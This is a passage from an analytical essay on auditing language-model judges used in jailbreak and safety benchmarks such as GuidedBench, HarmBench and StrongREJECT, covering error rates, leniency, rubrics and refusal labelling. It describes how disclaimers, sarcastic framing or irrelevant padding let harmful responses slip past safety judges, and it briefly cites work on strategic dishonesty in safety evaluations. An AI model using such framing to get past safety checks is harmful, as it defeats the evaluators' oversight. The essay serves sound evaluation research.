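A false-positive rate is a fraction of cases, so each case needs a yes or a no. PAIR, StrongREJECT and GuidedEval return graded scores, and Huang and colleagues give no threshold above which a score counts as acceptance. They probably used none and reported average scores instead. The first version of the paper calls the figures in the corresponding table average scores, and its garbled-text column is identical to the published one. That version also gives GuidedEval a figure of 3.33% for the ten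 cases of inconsistent content, which can't be a fraction of ten cases because a single acceptance would already make it 10%.

In the first version, PAIR's average score for those ten responses is exactly 10.00%, but very different behaviour could produce that average. PAIR would have made one serious mistake if it gave one response full marks and the rest zero, but arguably none if it gave every response one mark out of ten.

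For GuidedEval, the missing threshold matters even more. Suppose every question had five scoring points, and 45% of the general-advice responses received credit for one point while the rest received none. The average would be 9%, almost exactly the published figure. The false-positive rate would be 45% if any credit counted as acceptance, but zero if acceptance required three points. According to Huang and colleagues, PAIR and StrongREJECT scores mostly cluster near the two ends of their scales. GuidedEval scores are spread more evenly, so their average is a worse approximation to the acceptance rate.

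GuidedBench also reports that GuidedEval cuts the false-positive rate by up to 58.92% on invalid rephrasings and 28.17% on misunderstandings. These are percentage-point differences from HarmBench and StrongREJECT respectively, and they match the table in the paper's first version. In the published table, the differences are 58.34 and 31.73 points. Both corrections are small, and the second favours GuidedEval.

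### Whether the sorted responses had failed

The rates are also calculated as if every sorted response were harmless. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few contained some harmful information despite an obvious fault. A judge was right to accept these responses, but the table counts each acceptance as an error.

Labelling mistakes affect small false-positive rates proportionally more than large ones. If 10% of the responses in each category were in fact harmful and HarmBench correctly accepted all of them, 15 of its 20 acceptances on general advice would be correct, and its false-positive rate there would fall from 13% to about 4%. On invalid rephrasings, 29 of its 185 acceptances would be correct, and the rate would fall only from 64% to about 60%. The large rates would therefore stay large despite a fair number of labelling mistakes, but the small ones, including all of GuidedEval's,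 might come mostly from correct verdicts.

The study reports no comparison of Doubao's categories with human labels, so we can't tell how many responses Doubao put in the wrong category. The human check it describes covered only the judges' verdicts.

Huang and colleagues also ran the judge prompts on Doubao, one of their three evaluator models. The reported scores come from another evaluator, DeepSeek-V3, which reduces the conflict. But the three evaluators agreed on 94.01% of verdicts under GuidedEval, so they may well overlook the same things. If Doubao and DeepSeek-V3 both missed the harmful content in a response, Doubao would label the response a failure, DeepSeek-V3 would give it no points, and the table would record a correct rejection. Such shared errors could make all four language-model judges look better than they are, but they would not by themselves explain why GuidedEval does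 better than the other three, which ran on the same model.

The definitions of the categories could explain some of that. A response counts as general advice only if it mentions neither key harmful entities nor key steps, and GuidedEval awards points for exactly those two things. If Doubao applied the definition perfectly and the scoring points covered the key entities and steps, GuidedEval would score every response in the category at or near zero. A low rate in this category therefore mainly shows that two models applied similar criteria to the same text. The definitions of inconsistent content and invalid rephrasing require that the response contain no useful information, which overlaps less directly with GuidedEval's criteria.

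Oddly, GuidedEval's rate is highest for general advice, at 9.07%. Either Doubao placed some responses with key entities or steps in this category, or GuidedEval gave credit for generic text. Reading the responses that received points would show which, and would not take long, as the category contains only 151 responses.

Garbled text is the fairest test, because people can recognise endless repetition without deciding what makes an answer harmful. HarmBench accepted 170 of the 468 garbled responses, or 36.32%, whereas GuidedEval's average score on them was 3.64%. A few may have contained something harmful before the text broke down, but it is very unlikely that 170 did. This is good evidence that HarmBench's prompt, at least when run on DeepSeek-V3, accepts some responses that contain nothing useful. An auditor could make the other categories equally informative by having people label them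 from definitions that do not mention any judge's criteria.

### Agreement between evaluators and with people

A scoring system is hard to trust if its results change with the language model that runs it. Huang and colleagues scored each response with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, calculated the variance of the three scores and averaged it over all responses. The average variance was 0.0077 for GuidedEval, against 0.0429 for StrongREJECT, 0.0435 for HarmBench and 0.0450 for PAIR. The abstract of *GuidedBench* reports a reduction in variance of at least 76.03%.

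The abstract's minimum reduction of 76.03% is relative to one component of StrongREJECT, its specificity score. Relative to whole judges, the reductions are 82.1%, 82.3% and 82.9%, so the abstract understates that improvement. Relative to another StrongREJECT component, the convincingness score, the reduction is 72.6%, which is below the stated minimum.

Part of the reduction in variance comes from the scale. If one evaluator says yes and two say no under HarmBench, the scores are 1, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.222. If the evaluators disagree about one of five scoring points under GuidedEval, the scores might be 0.2, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.0089, which is 25 times smaller. Low scores also leave less room for variation, and a judge that always returned zero would have no variance. GuidedEval may also improve consistency because checking whether a listed item appears in a text takes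 less judgement than deciding how harmful the text is. The variance figures alone cannot separate these explanations.

The comparison with people is more direct evidence of accuracy. Two experts independently labelled 700 examples, drawn at random from 32,491, and agreed with each other on 93.43%. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with one expert on 97.14% and with the other on 94.86%. GPT-4o agreed with them on 92.49% and 88.54%, and Doubao on 92.79% and 89.47%.

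These rates look much less impressive after accounting for chance. GuidedEval's scores average about 12% across the combinations of method and model, so most verdicts were probably "no". If each expert also answered yes 12% of the time, they would agree on 79% of the examples by chance, and their 93% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.69, which is still good.

It is also unclear what the experts labelled. Four methods ran on two models and six ran on all five, which makes 38 combinations. With one response to each of the 180 core questions, that gives 6,840 responses, and the additional questions would add only a few hundred. The 32,491 examples are more than four times as many, which would make sense if each example were a verdict on a single scoring point. In that case, the experts confirmed that language models can tell whether a listed item appears in a response, but their check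 doesn't show whether the list captures what makes a response harmful.

### Harmful responses that judges reject

The five categories contain only supposed failures, so sorting responses into them cannot reveal the opposite error, a harmful response that a judge scores as harmless. Huang and colleagues give the example of a sarcastic response to a question about payment-card fraud that contained some harmful information. StrongREJECT, PAIR and HarmBench all scored it as harmless, apparently because of the tone, while GuidedEval gave it credit for the scoring points it contained.

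Safety disclaimers, educational framing and a large amount of irrelevant material around the harmful part can have the same effect. Keyword rules make this kind of error for a simpler reason. NegativeKeyword rejects a response that contains the word "illegally", even if the response complies fully with a harmful request. The labeller's codebook guards against one version of the mistake by excluding from "inconsistent content" any response that gives harmful information and only adds a disclaimer at the end.

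Huang and colleagues do not report how often any judge makes this error. They name five jailbreak methods whose success they believe older judges underestimate, four because of disclaimers or similar framing and one because of irrelevant material. Yet for all five, each of the three older language-model judges gave a higher average score than GuidedEval. These judges may well have wrongly rejected some responses, but this lowered their averages less than false positives and differences in scale raised them. To measure how often each judge makes the error, an auditor would have to start with responses that people had labelled as harmful and count how many the judge rejected.

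## How do the categories reveal a lenient or a strict judge?

Suppose a judge errs at random, misjudging one response in ten regardless of the reference label. Given 700 correct and 300 incorrect responses, it will wrongly reject about 70 correct ones (false negatives) and wrongly accept about 30 incorrect ones (false positives). A lenient judge makes more false positives than random error would produce, and a strict judge makes more false negatives. An auditor can count both kinds of error before anyone has sorted them by cause, so an excess of either kind is usually the first sign of scoring bias.

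The invented judge in the first section is only mildly strict. It made 80 false negatives and 20 false positives on a benchmark with this mix, where random slips alone would have produced 70 and 30. It rejected 11.4% of the correct responses and accepted 6.7% of the incorrect ones. The judge with 50 errors of each kind is lenient, because it accepted 16.7% of the incorrect responses and rejected only 7.1% of the correct ones. Its benchmark score of 70% is still exactly right because the errors cancel out.

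### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose a judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 20% of incorrect ones. The table shows the errors it would make on two invented benchmarks of 1,000 answers each.

| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 45 | 20 |
| 300 | 700 | 15 | 140 |

The judge is lenient on both benchmarks, since it is four times as likely to err on an incorrect answer as on a correct one. On the hard benchmark, 90% of its errors are false positives, so it looks lenient. On the easy one it looks strict, with 69% of its errors being false negatives, because more of the answers there are correct. Similarly, as models improve and answer more questions correctly on a single benchmark, an unchanged judge will seem to become stricter.

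An auditor who has only the misjudged cases and a rough idea of how many responses were correct can still test whether a judge is lenient or strict. If a judge has the same error rate on correct and incorrect responses, the share of false negatives among its errors equals the share of correct responses on the benchmark. A judge whose errors are 64% false negatives is therefore strict only if fewer than 64% of the responses were correct.

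Unequal error rates don't prove that a judge is biased. If most of the wrong answers are near misses and the correct ones repeat the answer key almost word for word, even a careful judge will err more often on the wrong ones.

### Two judges that erred in opposite directions

*RUMBA*, the benchmark of memory in long conversations, uses POLLUX, a model trained to grade Russian text, to judge its Russian version and DeepSeek-R1 to judge its English one. In the error analysis by Shevtsova and colleagues, a linguist sorted 77 errors by POLLUX and 96 by DeepSeek-R1. The labels "wrong" and "incomplete" count as incorrect, and "correct" and "over-informative" count as correct. An over-informative answer is correct but includes details that neither the question nor the reference answer supports.

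| People's label | Judge's label | POLLUX | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incomplete | 19 | 9 |
| Correct | Wrong | 2 | 1 |
| Over-informative | Incomplete | 13 | 1 |
| Over-informative | Wrong | 3 | 0 |
| **Too strict** | | **37** | **11** |
| Wrong | Over-informative | 19 | 11 |
| Wrong | Correct | 2 | 21 |
| Incomplete | Correct or over-informative | 0 | 4 |
| **Too lenient** | | **21** | **36** |
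| No effect on the score | | 19 | 49 |

Of the errors that changed the verdict, 63.8% of those by POLLUX, the Russian judge, were too strict, while 76.6% of those by DeepSeek-R1, the English judge, were too lenient. Shevtsova and colleagues conclude that POLLUX is biased towards strictness and DeepSeek-R1 towards leniency.

The evidence against DeepSeek-R1 is stronger. Of its 47 verdict-changing errors, 76.6% were lenient. A judge that erred equally often on correct and incorrect answers would produce that share only if about 77% of the answers were incorrect. Even the weakest of the 13 systems tested in English answered 35% of the questions correctly, so at most 65% of its answers were incorrect. DeepSeek-R1 therefore looks lenient whichever system's answers it was grading, although 47 errors would be weak evidence if it was grading the weakest system.

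Whether POLLUX looks strict or lenient depends on what share of the answers it judged were correct. It rejected 37 correct answers and accepted 21 incorrect ones, and the 13 systems tested in Russian scored between 35% and 84%. If all these errors came from the weakest system's 1,543 answers, POLLUX rejected 6.9% of the correct answers and accepted 2.1% of the incorrect ones, which is strict. If they came from the strongest system's answers, it rejected 2.9% and accepted 8.3%, which is lenient. For any of the seven systems that scored above 63.8%, the same errors would mean that POLLUX was more likely to err on an incorrect answer than on a correct one.

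For POLLUX, the individual categories are more informative than the totals. Its standard scale has only three labels, and Shevtsova and colleagues added "over-informative" for this benchmark. That label was either the correct one or the one POLLUX gave in 45 of its 77 errors, including 19 of the 21 lenient ones. Without those cases, POLLUX made 21 strict errors and 2 lenient ones. This suggests that it is strict on the scale it was built for and unreliable with the extra label, which it gave to 19 answers that were wrong. The sample is small, but the two problems would need different fixes, and the overall figure of 63.8% does not reveal either.

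According to the linguist, DeepSeek-R1 misidentified the central meaning of the answer in 87 of its 96 cases, compared with 50 of 77 for POLLUX. DeepSeek-R1's largest group of lenient errors was 21 wrong answers that it called correct outright.

This does not show that judges are stricter in Russian than in English, because the two judges differ in language, training and underlying model, and any of these could explain the difference. Shevtsova and colleagues used two judges because they found no single one with comparable evidence of agreement with people in both languages, and they warn that some of the difference between the Russian and English scores may come from the judges. If each set of errors came from one system's answers, POLLUX lowered the score by 1.0 percentage point and DeepSeek-R1 raised it by 1.6. Models that received the whole conversation scored on average 1.7 points higher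 in English, less than the 2.7 points that the two judges' errors could account for. Running DeepSeek-R1 on the Russian answers as well would help to separate the effect of the judge from that of the language.

### Other lenient and strict judges

In *SLMJury*, the study of small judges, 60–65% of the top three judges' errors were false positives, meaning that the judge accepted an incorrect answer. The mix of correct and incorrect answers probably makes this leniency look milder than it is. The two models that wrote the answers got 95% and 82% right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Phi-4, the best judge, was right 89.55% of the time, so 10.45% of its verdicts were wrong. If 75% of all the answers were correct and 62.5% of Phi-4's errors were false positives, it accepted about 26% of the incorrect answers and rejected about 5% of the correct ones.

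But some of those "incorrect" answers may have been correct. The reference label came from a program that extracted the final answer and compared it with the key, and the program marked a response incorrect if it could not extract an answer. If a judge found the right answer in such a response and accepted it, its correct verdict would be counted as a false positive.

The accuracy figures give some reason to suspect that some reference labels are wrong. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the judge was given the answer key and mostly had to compare two letters. Yet Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, reached only 88.0% when it could reason at length, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion reached 87.9%. It would be odd for such different judges to be lenient to nearly the same degree. Errors in about 12% of the reference labels would explain the similar scores more simply,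 but confirming this would require reading the cases where both judges disagreed with the labels.

False negatives were rarer in *SLMJury* and had more specific causes. On competition mathematics, judges sometimes rejected correct solutions that used unusual notation, and on general reasoning they misread the context that the right answer depended on.

The fire-safety benchmark is a clearer case of strictness. People accepted 72.0% of the answers, and GPT-4o misjudged 11.7% overall. If its errors had been equally likely on accepted and rejected answers, about 8.4% of all answers would have been false negatives and 3.3% false positives. Chae and colleagues found 10.8% and 0.9%. GPT-4o therefore rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, and accepted about 3% of those that people rejected.

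Chae and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o penalised extra detail, but elsewhere in the paper they suggest nearly the opposite, that it rejected accurate answers that weren't specific enough. Both could be true if the judge treats the official answer's level of detail as the standard. Its prompt included the instruction to check whether an answer was correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", which could explain why it rejected vague answers but not why it rejected detailed ones. An auditor could find out how common each error is by sorting the false negatives into those with less detail than the official answer, about the same amount, or more, and sorting a sample of accepted answers the same way.

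The human raters may also have been generous. They were two of the paper's authors and had no specialised legal training, although they did have the official answers and the relevant regulations. The close agreement between them doesn't rule this out, since two people can be generous in the same way.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur et al., 2024), an earlier audit, examined both the direction of errors and the kind of answer that caused them. It sorted wrong answers to trivia questions by five error codes: wrong entity, underspecified answer, too few entities, too many entities, and other. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B usually rejected answers that named the wrong entity, but had much more trouble rejecting underspecified ones.

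Thakur and colleagues also estimated each judge's leniency. They assumed that a judge applies the proper criteria to some responses and guesses on the rest, then calculated how often it must guess "correct" to produce its error rates. Under this assumption, the share of guesses that are "correct" equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. It was more than half for most of their judges. For the invented judge with 80 false negatives and 20 false positives, it is 6.7 / (6.7 + 11.4), or 37%, which is somewhat strict.

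GPT-4 Turbo failed to reject most of the few responses in the "other" category, such as "I do not know". General leniency does not easily explain these errors, because a lenient judge might accept an answer that is almost right, but "I do not know" gives no answer. The errors seem to depend on the kind of response.

### A shifted threshold or a preference

A judge can be lenient in two ways. It may have a low threshold and accept weaker answers of every kind. Or it may be biased toward certain responses, such as long or fluent ones or those written by a model from its own family, and accept them when it would reject equally bad responses of another kind. Both kinds of leniency can produce the same number of false positives.

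| | Long, correct | Short, correct | Long, incorrect | Short, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 92% | 92% | 20% | 20% |
| Judge B accepts | 98% | 86% | 34% | 6% |

If half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones are long, both judges accept 92% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones, so both are lenient overall. But Judge A treats long and short answers alike, while Judge B accepts long incorrect answers almost six times as often as short ones. A system could raise its score with Judge B by writing longer answers.

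The auditor can detect a shifted threshold by comparing the judge's error rate on correct responses with its error rate on incorrect ones. Detecting a preference, such as one for long answers, requires comparing responses with the same reference label, because long answers may be correct more often than short ones. It helps to make this comparison among both correct and incorrect responses. Judge B accepts long answers more often than short ones in both groups, which points to a preference for length rather than, for example, greater difficulty in finding mistakes in a long text.

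Fluency is harder to isolate than length, because fluent answers may differ from clumsy ones in many other respects. An auditor can have someone rewrite the answers in clumsier language without changing their content, and count how many verdicts change. *SLMJury* describes a related problem. When Qwen2.5-3B could reason at length instead of giving a one-word verdict, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 96.0% to 85.5%. The errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct working but a wrong final answer. According to the paper, the judge followed the plausible steps and overlooked the answer. This weakness affects a particular kind of response, and a stricter threshold might not remove it.

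Detecting self-preference requires a second judge. Suppose a judge accepts 25% of the incorrect answers from its own family of models and 15% of those from other families. The difference may arise because its own family's mistakes are harder to spot. If a judge from an unrelated family accepts 24% and 15% of the same answers, the first judge shows hardly any self-preference. If the unrelated judge accepts 15% of both, self-preference becomes a much better explanation. Shevtsova and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by not using GPT models as judges, because GPT models were among the systems they were testing.

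In the fire-safety study, GPT-4o was strict when grading its own answers. A strong self-preference would have pushed the errors towards leniency. But the human check covered only GPT-4o's answers, so GPT-4o may have been even stricter with other models' answers. Because a strict threshold can hide a preference, the direction of the errors cannot replace the comparison between kinds of response.

### Repairing the instructions

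The simplest way to correct a strict judge is to tell it to be more lenient, and a lenient judge to be stricter. *SLMJury* tested such instructions on judges that had not been diagnosed with either fault, and the instructions sometimes made them much less accurate. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to give partial credit and forgive minor errors reduced its accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, because it began to accept incorrect solutions with plausible reasoning. Telling Phi-4-mini to be strict reduced its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length, because it began to reject correct solutions.

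The accuracy of Qwen3-14B's one-word verdicts changed by less than 0.2 points under either instruction. Its threshold may still have moved, since new false positives could have replaced false negatives. An auditor who tries such a repair should measure both error rates before and after.

Another option is to change the rubric, the written instructions that define each score. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested five ways of presenting a rubric to a judge. The simplest gave the judge the whole rubric in one prompt. In the other four, a language model rewrote the rubric in more detail, the judge checked a list of items one by one, a model split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, or a program called DSPy searched for the prompt that worked best on artificial examples.

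Five language models judged four benchmarks: school essays, answers to biology questions, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to the harmful requests in HarmBench. Experts or other trained people had already scored every response. Dev and colleagues measured the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, adjusted for the length of the scale. The table gives this error for GPT-4.1 as a percentage. The third row covers both the item lists for biology and DNA orders and the weighted sub-criteria for essays and HarmBench.

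| Rubric given to GPT-4.1 | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Rewritten in more detail | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| Split into items or sub-criteria | 13.6 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 23.5 |
| Prompt optimised by DSPy | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |

Putting the whole rubric in one prompt gave the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and tied for the lowest in one more. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Item lists helped some of the weaker judges, reducing Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%. Splitting a rubric into parts, as GuidedEval does with its scoring points, can therefore help, but it doesn't do so reliably.

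The report's main claim is that the single rubric reduces error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That reduction mostly measures the effect of a better model, because the baselines received the same rubric. On HarmBench, the baseline was Prometheus, an older model trained for grading, with an error of 34.6%, compared with 9.8% for GPT-4.1. On the DNA orders, it was GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, with 12.9% compared with 3.8%. Dev and colleagues attribute the gap with Prometheus mainly to its weaker underlying model. Only the comparisons within one model, as in the table, test the rubric. They show that elaborate alternatives often made a judge worse, but they don't show that the plain rubric repaired a faulty judge.

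The error measure also treats a score one point too high the same as a score one point too low. On HarmBench, four judges had errors between 9.8% and 14.6% with the original rubric, but between 43.6% and 43.7% with the rewritten one. One likely explanation is that the new wording led all four to give nearly every response the same score. Counting how many scores were too high and how many were too low would show whether it had made them extremely lenient or extremely strict.

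Four of the five judges came from OpenAI and none was a reasoning model, so the ranking of methods may not hold for newer judges. Dev and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks are too easy to reveal further improvements. They also suspect that the prompts tuned on artificial examples failed because those examples did not resemble real responses. Their comparison with non-expert graders slightly favoured GPT-4.1, but it included only three such graders on each of two benchmarks.

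An audit makes it possible to rewrite the rubric using the judge's own misjudged cases, which none of the five methods did. For the fire-safety judge, the auditor might add a rule against failing a response because it includes correct details beyond the official answer. The auditor would then run the old and new rubrics on responses not used in the audit, and compare the false-negative rate on detailed answers and the overall false-positive rate. If the rule works, GPT-4o should accept more of the correct detailed answers without also accepting wrong ones.

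## When do refusals cause the errors?

A judge with a sensible standard can still misjudge a response because of a refusal. The response may say it refuses but then supply the harmful content, or it may agree to help but supply nothing. The judge may also refuse to grade the response, which leaves a gap in the data. The table shows how each case affects the harmfulness score on a safety benchmark.

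| Case | Effect on the harmfulness score | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| The response refuses in words but complies in substance | Too low (false negative) | Misjudged responses with phrases such as "I cannot", followed by harmful content |
| The response agrees in words but gives nothing | Too high (false positive) | Misjudged responses that open with "Sure" and contain nothing useful |
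| The judge declines to grade | Depends on how the script treats missing verdicts | Blank verdicts, refusal text or filter errors in the judge's output |

The same errors occur on benchmarks that test whether answers are correct. If a model replies "I can't be certain, but it was Peking", a judge that treats the first clause as a refusal will reject a correct answer.

### Refusal wording around a real answer

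Researchers still use keyword rules, which make this error. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list. A model could therefore raise its refusal rate just by adding disclaimers. The study also uses a language model to rate each response's harmfulness from 1 to 5, so an auditor could look for responses with both a refusal phrase and a high rating.

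Language-model judges can make the same error if one item overrides the rest, as in StrongREJECT, where a refusal sets the whole score to zero. Suppose a response opens by declining but then gives complete instructions, and the judge gives it full marks for specificity and convincingness. Marking it as a refusal would lower its score from the maximum to zero. Auditors can find such cases by looking for responses marked as both refusals and highly specific, a combination that should be rare. To check whether the refusal wording caused the verdict, they can delete that sentence and have the judge grade the response again.

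A codebook can rule the error out explicitly. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, counts a response as harmful if it meaningfully facilitates harm, even if it includes a disclaimer or a partial refusal.

### Agreement with nothing behind it

Judges can avoid the opposite error by checking whether a response contains useful content instead of whether it sounds willing. The judge in *RAS* (2026) returns 1 only if the response contains content that can "directly assist with or resolve the request". It returns 0 for outright refusals and for related material that does not help, so an empty "Sure, I can help" gets 0.

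The drawback is that the 0 label covers both refusals and failed attempts. A model that writes nonsense in Yoruba will look as safe in that language as one that understands the request and declines it. *AfriGuard* distinguishes the two by rating safety and language quality together, and does not count incoherence as evidence of safe behaviour.

### When the judge declines to grade

Judges have to read the harmful responses they grade, and some refuse to grade them. In *GuidedBench*, GPT-4o declined 2.44% of gradings and GPT-4o-mini declined 5.5%, while DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao declined none. *GuidedBench* had set a limit of 5%, so it dropped GPT-4o-mini. It kept GPT-4o and replaced the missing verdicts with top scores, so GPT-4o's average score could be too high by at most 2.44 percentage points.

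That limit applies only to the overall average. If one jailbreak method accounted for a tenth of the responses and all of the refusals to grade, that method's score could be too high by 24 points. The published scores don't have this problem because they come from DeepSeek-V3.

Sometimes the question alone determines whether the judge declines. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a study of a Brazilian Portuguese model, used Claude as the judge on a general benchmark with six safety questions. Claude refused to score two of them whatever the response was. The report still gave a safety average, without showing that it covered only four questions. The comparison between models remained fair because the same two questions were missing for every model, but it used a third fewer questions. The study recommends reporting the judge's refusal rate for each question.

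A missing score doesn't prove that the judge refused. An audit in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that 112 refusal-score files were missing for one harmfulness benchmark and 109 for each of two others. A crashed job could leave the same gap as a refusal, so the script should record why each verdict is missing.

### Dropping or filling the missing verdicts

Missing verdicts do the most damage when the judge declines to judge harmful responses more often than harmless ones. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) put 1,124 questions to four chatbots to test whether their answers respect the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two of the researchers labelled the answers, and four language models then judged the 3,356 labelled either "aligned" or "misaligned" with the Declaration. One of these judges, the Qatari model Fanar, returned only 2,178 verdicts with the simplest prompt because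 its provider's safety filter rejected the other requests.

The published tables show that the filter rejected 486 of the 2,258 aligned answers (22%) and 692 of the 1,098 misaligned ones (63%). The share of answers that Fanar appears to find misaligned therefore depends heavily on how these 1,178 ungraded answers are counted.

| Treatment of missing verdicts | Share misaligned | Agreement with people |
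|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 147 of 2,178 (6.7%) | 86.4% |
| Counted as aligned (safe) | 147 of 3,356 (4.4%) | 70.5% |
| Counted as misaligned (harmful) | 1,325 of 3,356 (39.5%) | 76.7% |
| People's labels, for comparison | 1,098 of 3,356 (32.7%) | |

Dropping the missing verdicts gives the best agreement but puts the share of misaligned answers at about a fifth of its true value. Counting them as misaligned brings the share closest to people's, partly because the 486 aligned answers this wrongly adds to the misaligned total offset the 278 misaligned answers that Fanar graded but missed.

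The filter explains the fall in the misalignment rate from 32.7% to 18.6%, and Fanar's leniency explains the further fall to 6.7%. People had labelled 406 of the 2,178 graded answers as misaligned, so even a perfect judge would have reported 18.6% on them. Fanar flagged 128 of the misaligned answers, which is 32% of those it graded but only 12% of all 1,098.

The two problems also respond differently to better instructions, which made the judge less lenient but had little effect on the filter. When Raad and colleagues gave Fanar more detailed instructions and four worked examples, it flagged 45% of the misaligned answers it graded, up from 32%. The number it graded hardly changed, from 406 to 409.

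The treatment of missing verdicts can change the ranking of the chatbots. The filter rejected 27% of ChatGPT's answers, 44% of Grok's, 45% of Gemini's and 14% of those from Fanar's own chatbot. If the missing verdicts are dropped, the judge ranks the four in the same order as people do, with ChatGPT best. If they count as misaligned, Fanar's chatbot moves into first place, with 18% of its answers misaligned against 29% of ChatGPT's. People labelled 20% of Fanar's answers and 13% of ChatGPT's as misaligned.

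This does not show that Fanar favoured its own family. Before the judging began, the researchers had set aside 140 of the Fanar chatbot's answers as "not applicable", many because the provider had filtered them out. Fanar's remaining set may therefore have lacked the answers most likely to trigger the filter.

An auditor who cannot grade the missing cases can report both extremes, here 4.4% and 39.5%. The gap between them always equals the share of ungraded responses, so it makes sense to limit that share, as *GuidedBench* does. When 2.44% of responses are ungraded, the way they are counted barely affects the average, but at 35% the judge's score is nearly useless without further grading.

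A second judge or a person can grade the missing cases instead. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, people read the 124 texts for which the judge gave no usable label and found 56% of them hateful, compared with 31% of the whole dataset. Dropping these texts would have removed hateful texts disproportionately. The study does not report whether the judge refused to label them or used the wrong format.

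Labels supplied by people improve the dataset but don't measure the judge's accuracy. The study's 87.6% agreement on 900 texts includes cases that people labelled. If all 124 of those cases were in the sample and counted as matches, agreement on the other 776 texts was 85.6% (664 texts).

### Recognising a refusal

A judge that is willing to grade may still fail to recognise a refusal. When *GuidedBench* compared the scores of three evaluator models, StrongREJECT's refusal item had the highest variance, at 0.0657, compared with 0.0321 for specificity and 0.0281 for convincingness. However, items graded on a scale tend to have lower variance than yes-or-no items, so HarmBench's yes-or-no verdict is a fairer comparison for the refusal item.

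A two-to-one split has a variance of 0.222, so the refusal item's average implies that the evaluators split on about 30% of responses, and HarmBench's average of 0.0435 implies a split on about 20%. (If the study divided by two instead of three when computing variance, the figures are 20% and 13%.) Either way, the evaluators disagreed on whether a response refused about 1.5 times as often as on whether it was harmful. The top scores that replaced GPT-4o's missing verdicts are unlikely to explain this, because they made up 2.44% of gradings and could account for at most 0.005 of the variance.

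The HateBench re-study used GPT-5-mini as a judge to label 16,524 texts written by language models as hateful, not hateful or "not applicable", which meant that the writing model had refused. The researchers excluded the 5,571 texts labelled "not applicable", so a refusal mislabelled as "not hateful" would stay in the dataset. In the check on 900 texts, people and the judge disagreed on 112, and in 33 of these the judge had labelled a refusal as "not hateful".

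All the disagreements on GPT-4's texts were of this kind. They made up 17% of the 100 GPT-4 texts checked, which would be about 310 of the 1,836 in the full dataset. The judge labelled 699 of GPT-4's texts "not hateful", so nearly half of those may be refusals. The estimate is rough because the sample was small, but anyone testing a hate-speech detector on those 699 texts may largely be testing it on refusals.

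The judge also used the "not applicable" label when it should not have. On the original HateBench dataset, from which refusals had already been removed, it gave this label to 48 texts, 29 of which people had labelled as hateful. If a benchmark excludes such texts, it loses real examples of the hateful text it is meant to measure.

High overall agreement is weak evidence that a grader labels refusals correctly if refusals are rare. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, had GPT-5 label answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or refused. Its labels matched a person's on 98.0% of answers to questions with one correct answer and 99.3% where several were possible. But none of the models refused either kind of question, so the check mostly tested the other two labels. For ambiguous questions, the same study gives refusals and requests for clarification a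 single label and scores both as correct. This made little difference here, since the models gave such responses at most 3.5% of the time. But a more cautious model would get credit for refusing even if it hadn't noticed the ambiguity.

### A separate refusal label

One fix is to score the refusal and the content separately. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety study, gives every response two yes-or-no labels. "Refusal" means the response declines, deflects or replaces the requested content with a safety warning. "Unsafe compliance" means it supplies useful content that advances the harmful behaviour. Both labels can be "yes" for the same response. The study does not fill in missing verdicts.

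The two labels distinguish cases that a single score merges. A response that refuses in words but complies in substance gets both, and an empty "Sure" gets neither. An auditor can then check whether the judge's errors are concentrated in either group.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) does something similar for AI agents, which can write one thing and do another. It uses GPT-4o to label whether the agent's prose contains a safety refusal, and scores harm separately. The label applies only if the agent objects because the request is harmful or disallowed, so "I don't have access to that file" does not count.

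Partial refusals remain difficult to classify because researchers disagree about what counts as a refusal. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) first filtered out refusals with a judge that also flagged partial refusals, and refusals followed by general information about the harmful topic. The researchers considered these false positives and rewrote the judge's instructions so that such responses no longer count as refusals. The new judge agreed closely with the researchers' labels, but they had also switched from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5-mini, so the improvement may not come from the instructions.

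A response might decline to explain how to run a scam and then describe in general terms how such scams work. This is not a refusal under the rewritten instructions, but it probably is under the multilingual study's definition. Under that definition, it may also count as unsafe compliance, depending on how useful the description is. Refusal rates from the two studies are therefore not comparable, even if both judges apply their instructions perfectly.

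Two yes-or-no labels also don't record how much of the request the response fulfilled. A response that refuses one part of a harmful request and answers the other four gets the same pair of labels as one that refuses four parts and answers the fifth. GuidedEval's scoring points could distinguish these responses, giving perhaps 80% to the first and 20% to the second, but someone has to write a list of points for every question.

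## When is the question, the answer key or an ambiguous output at fault?

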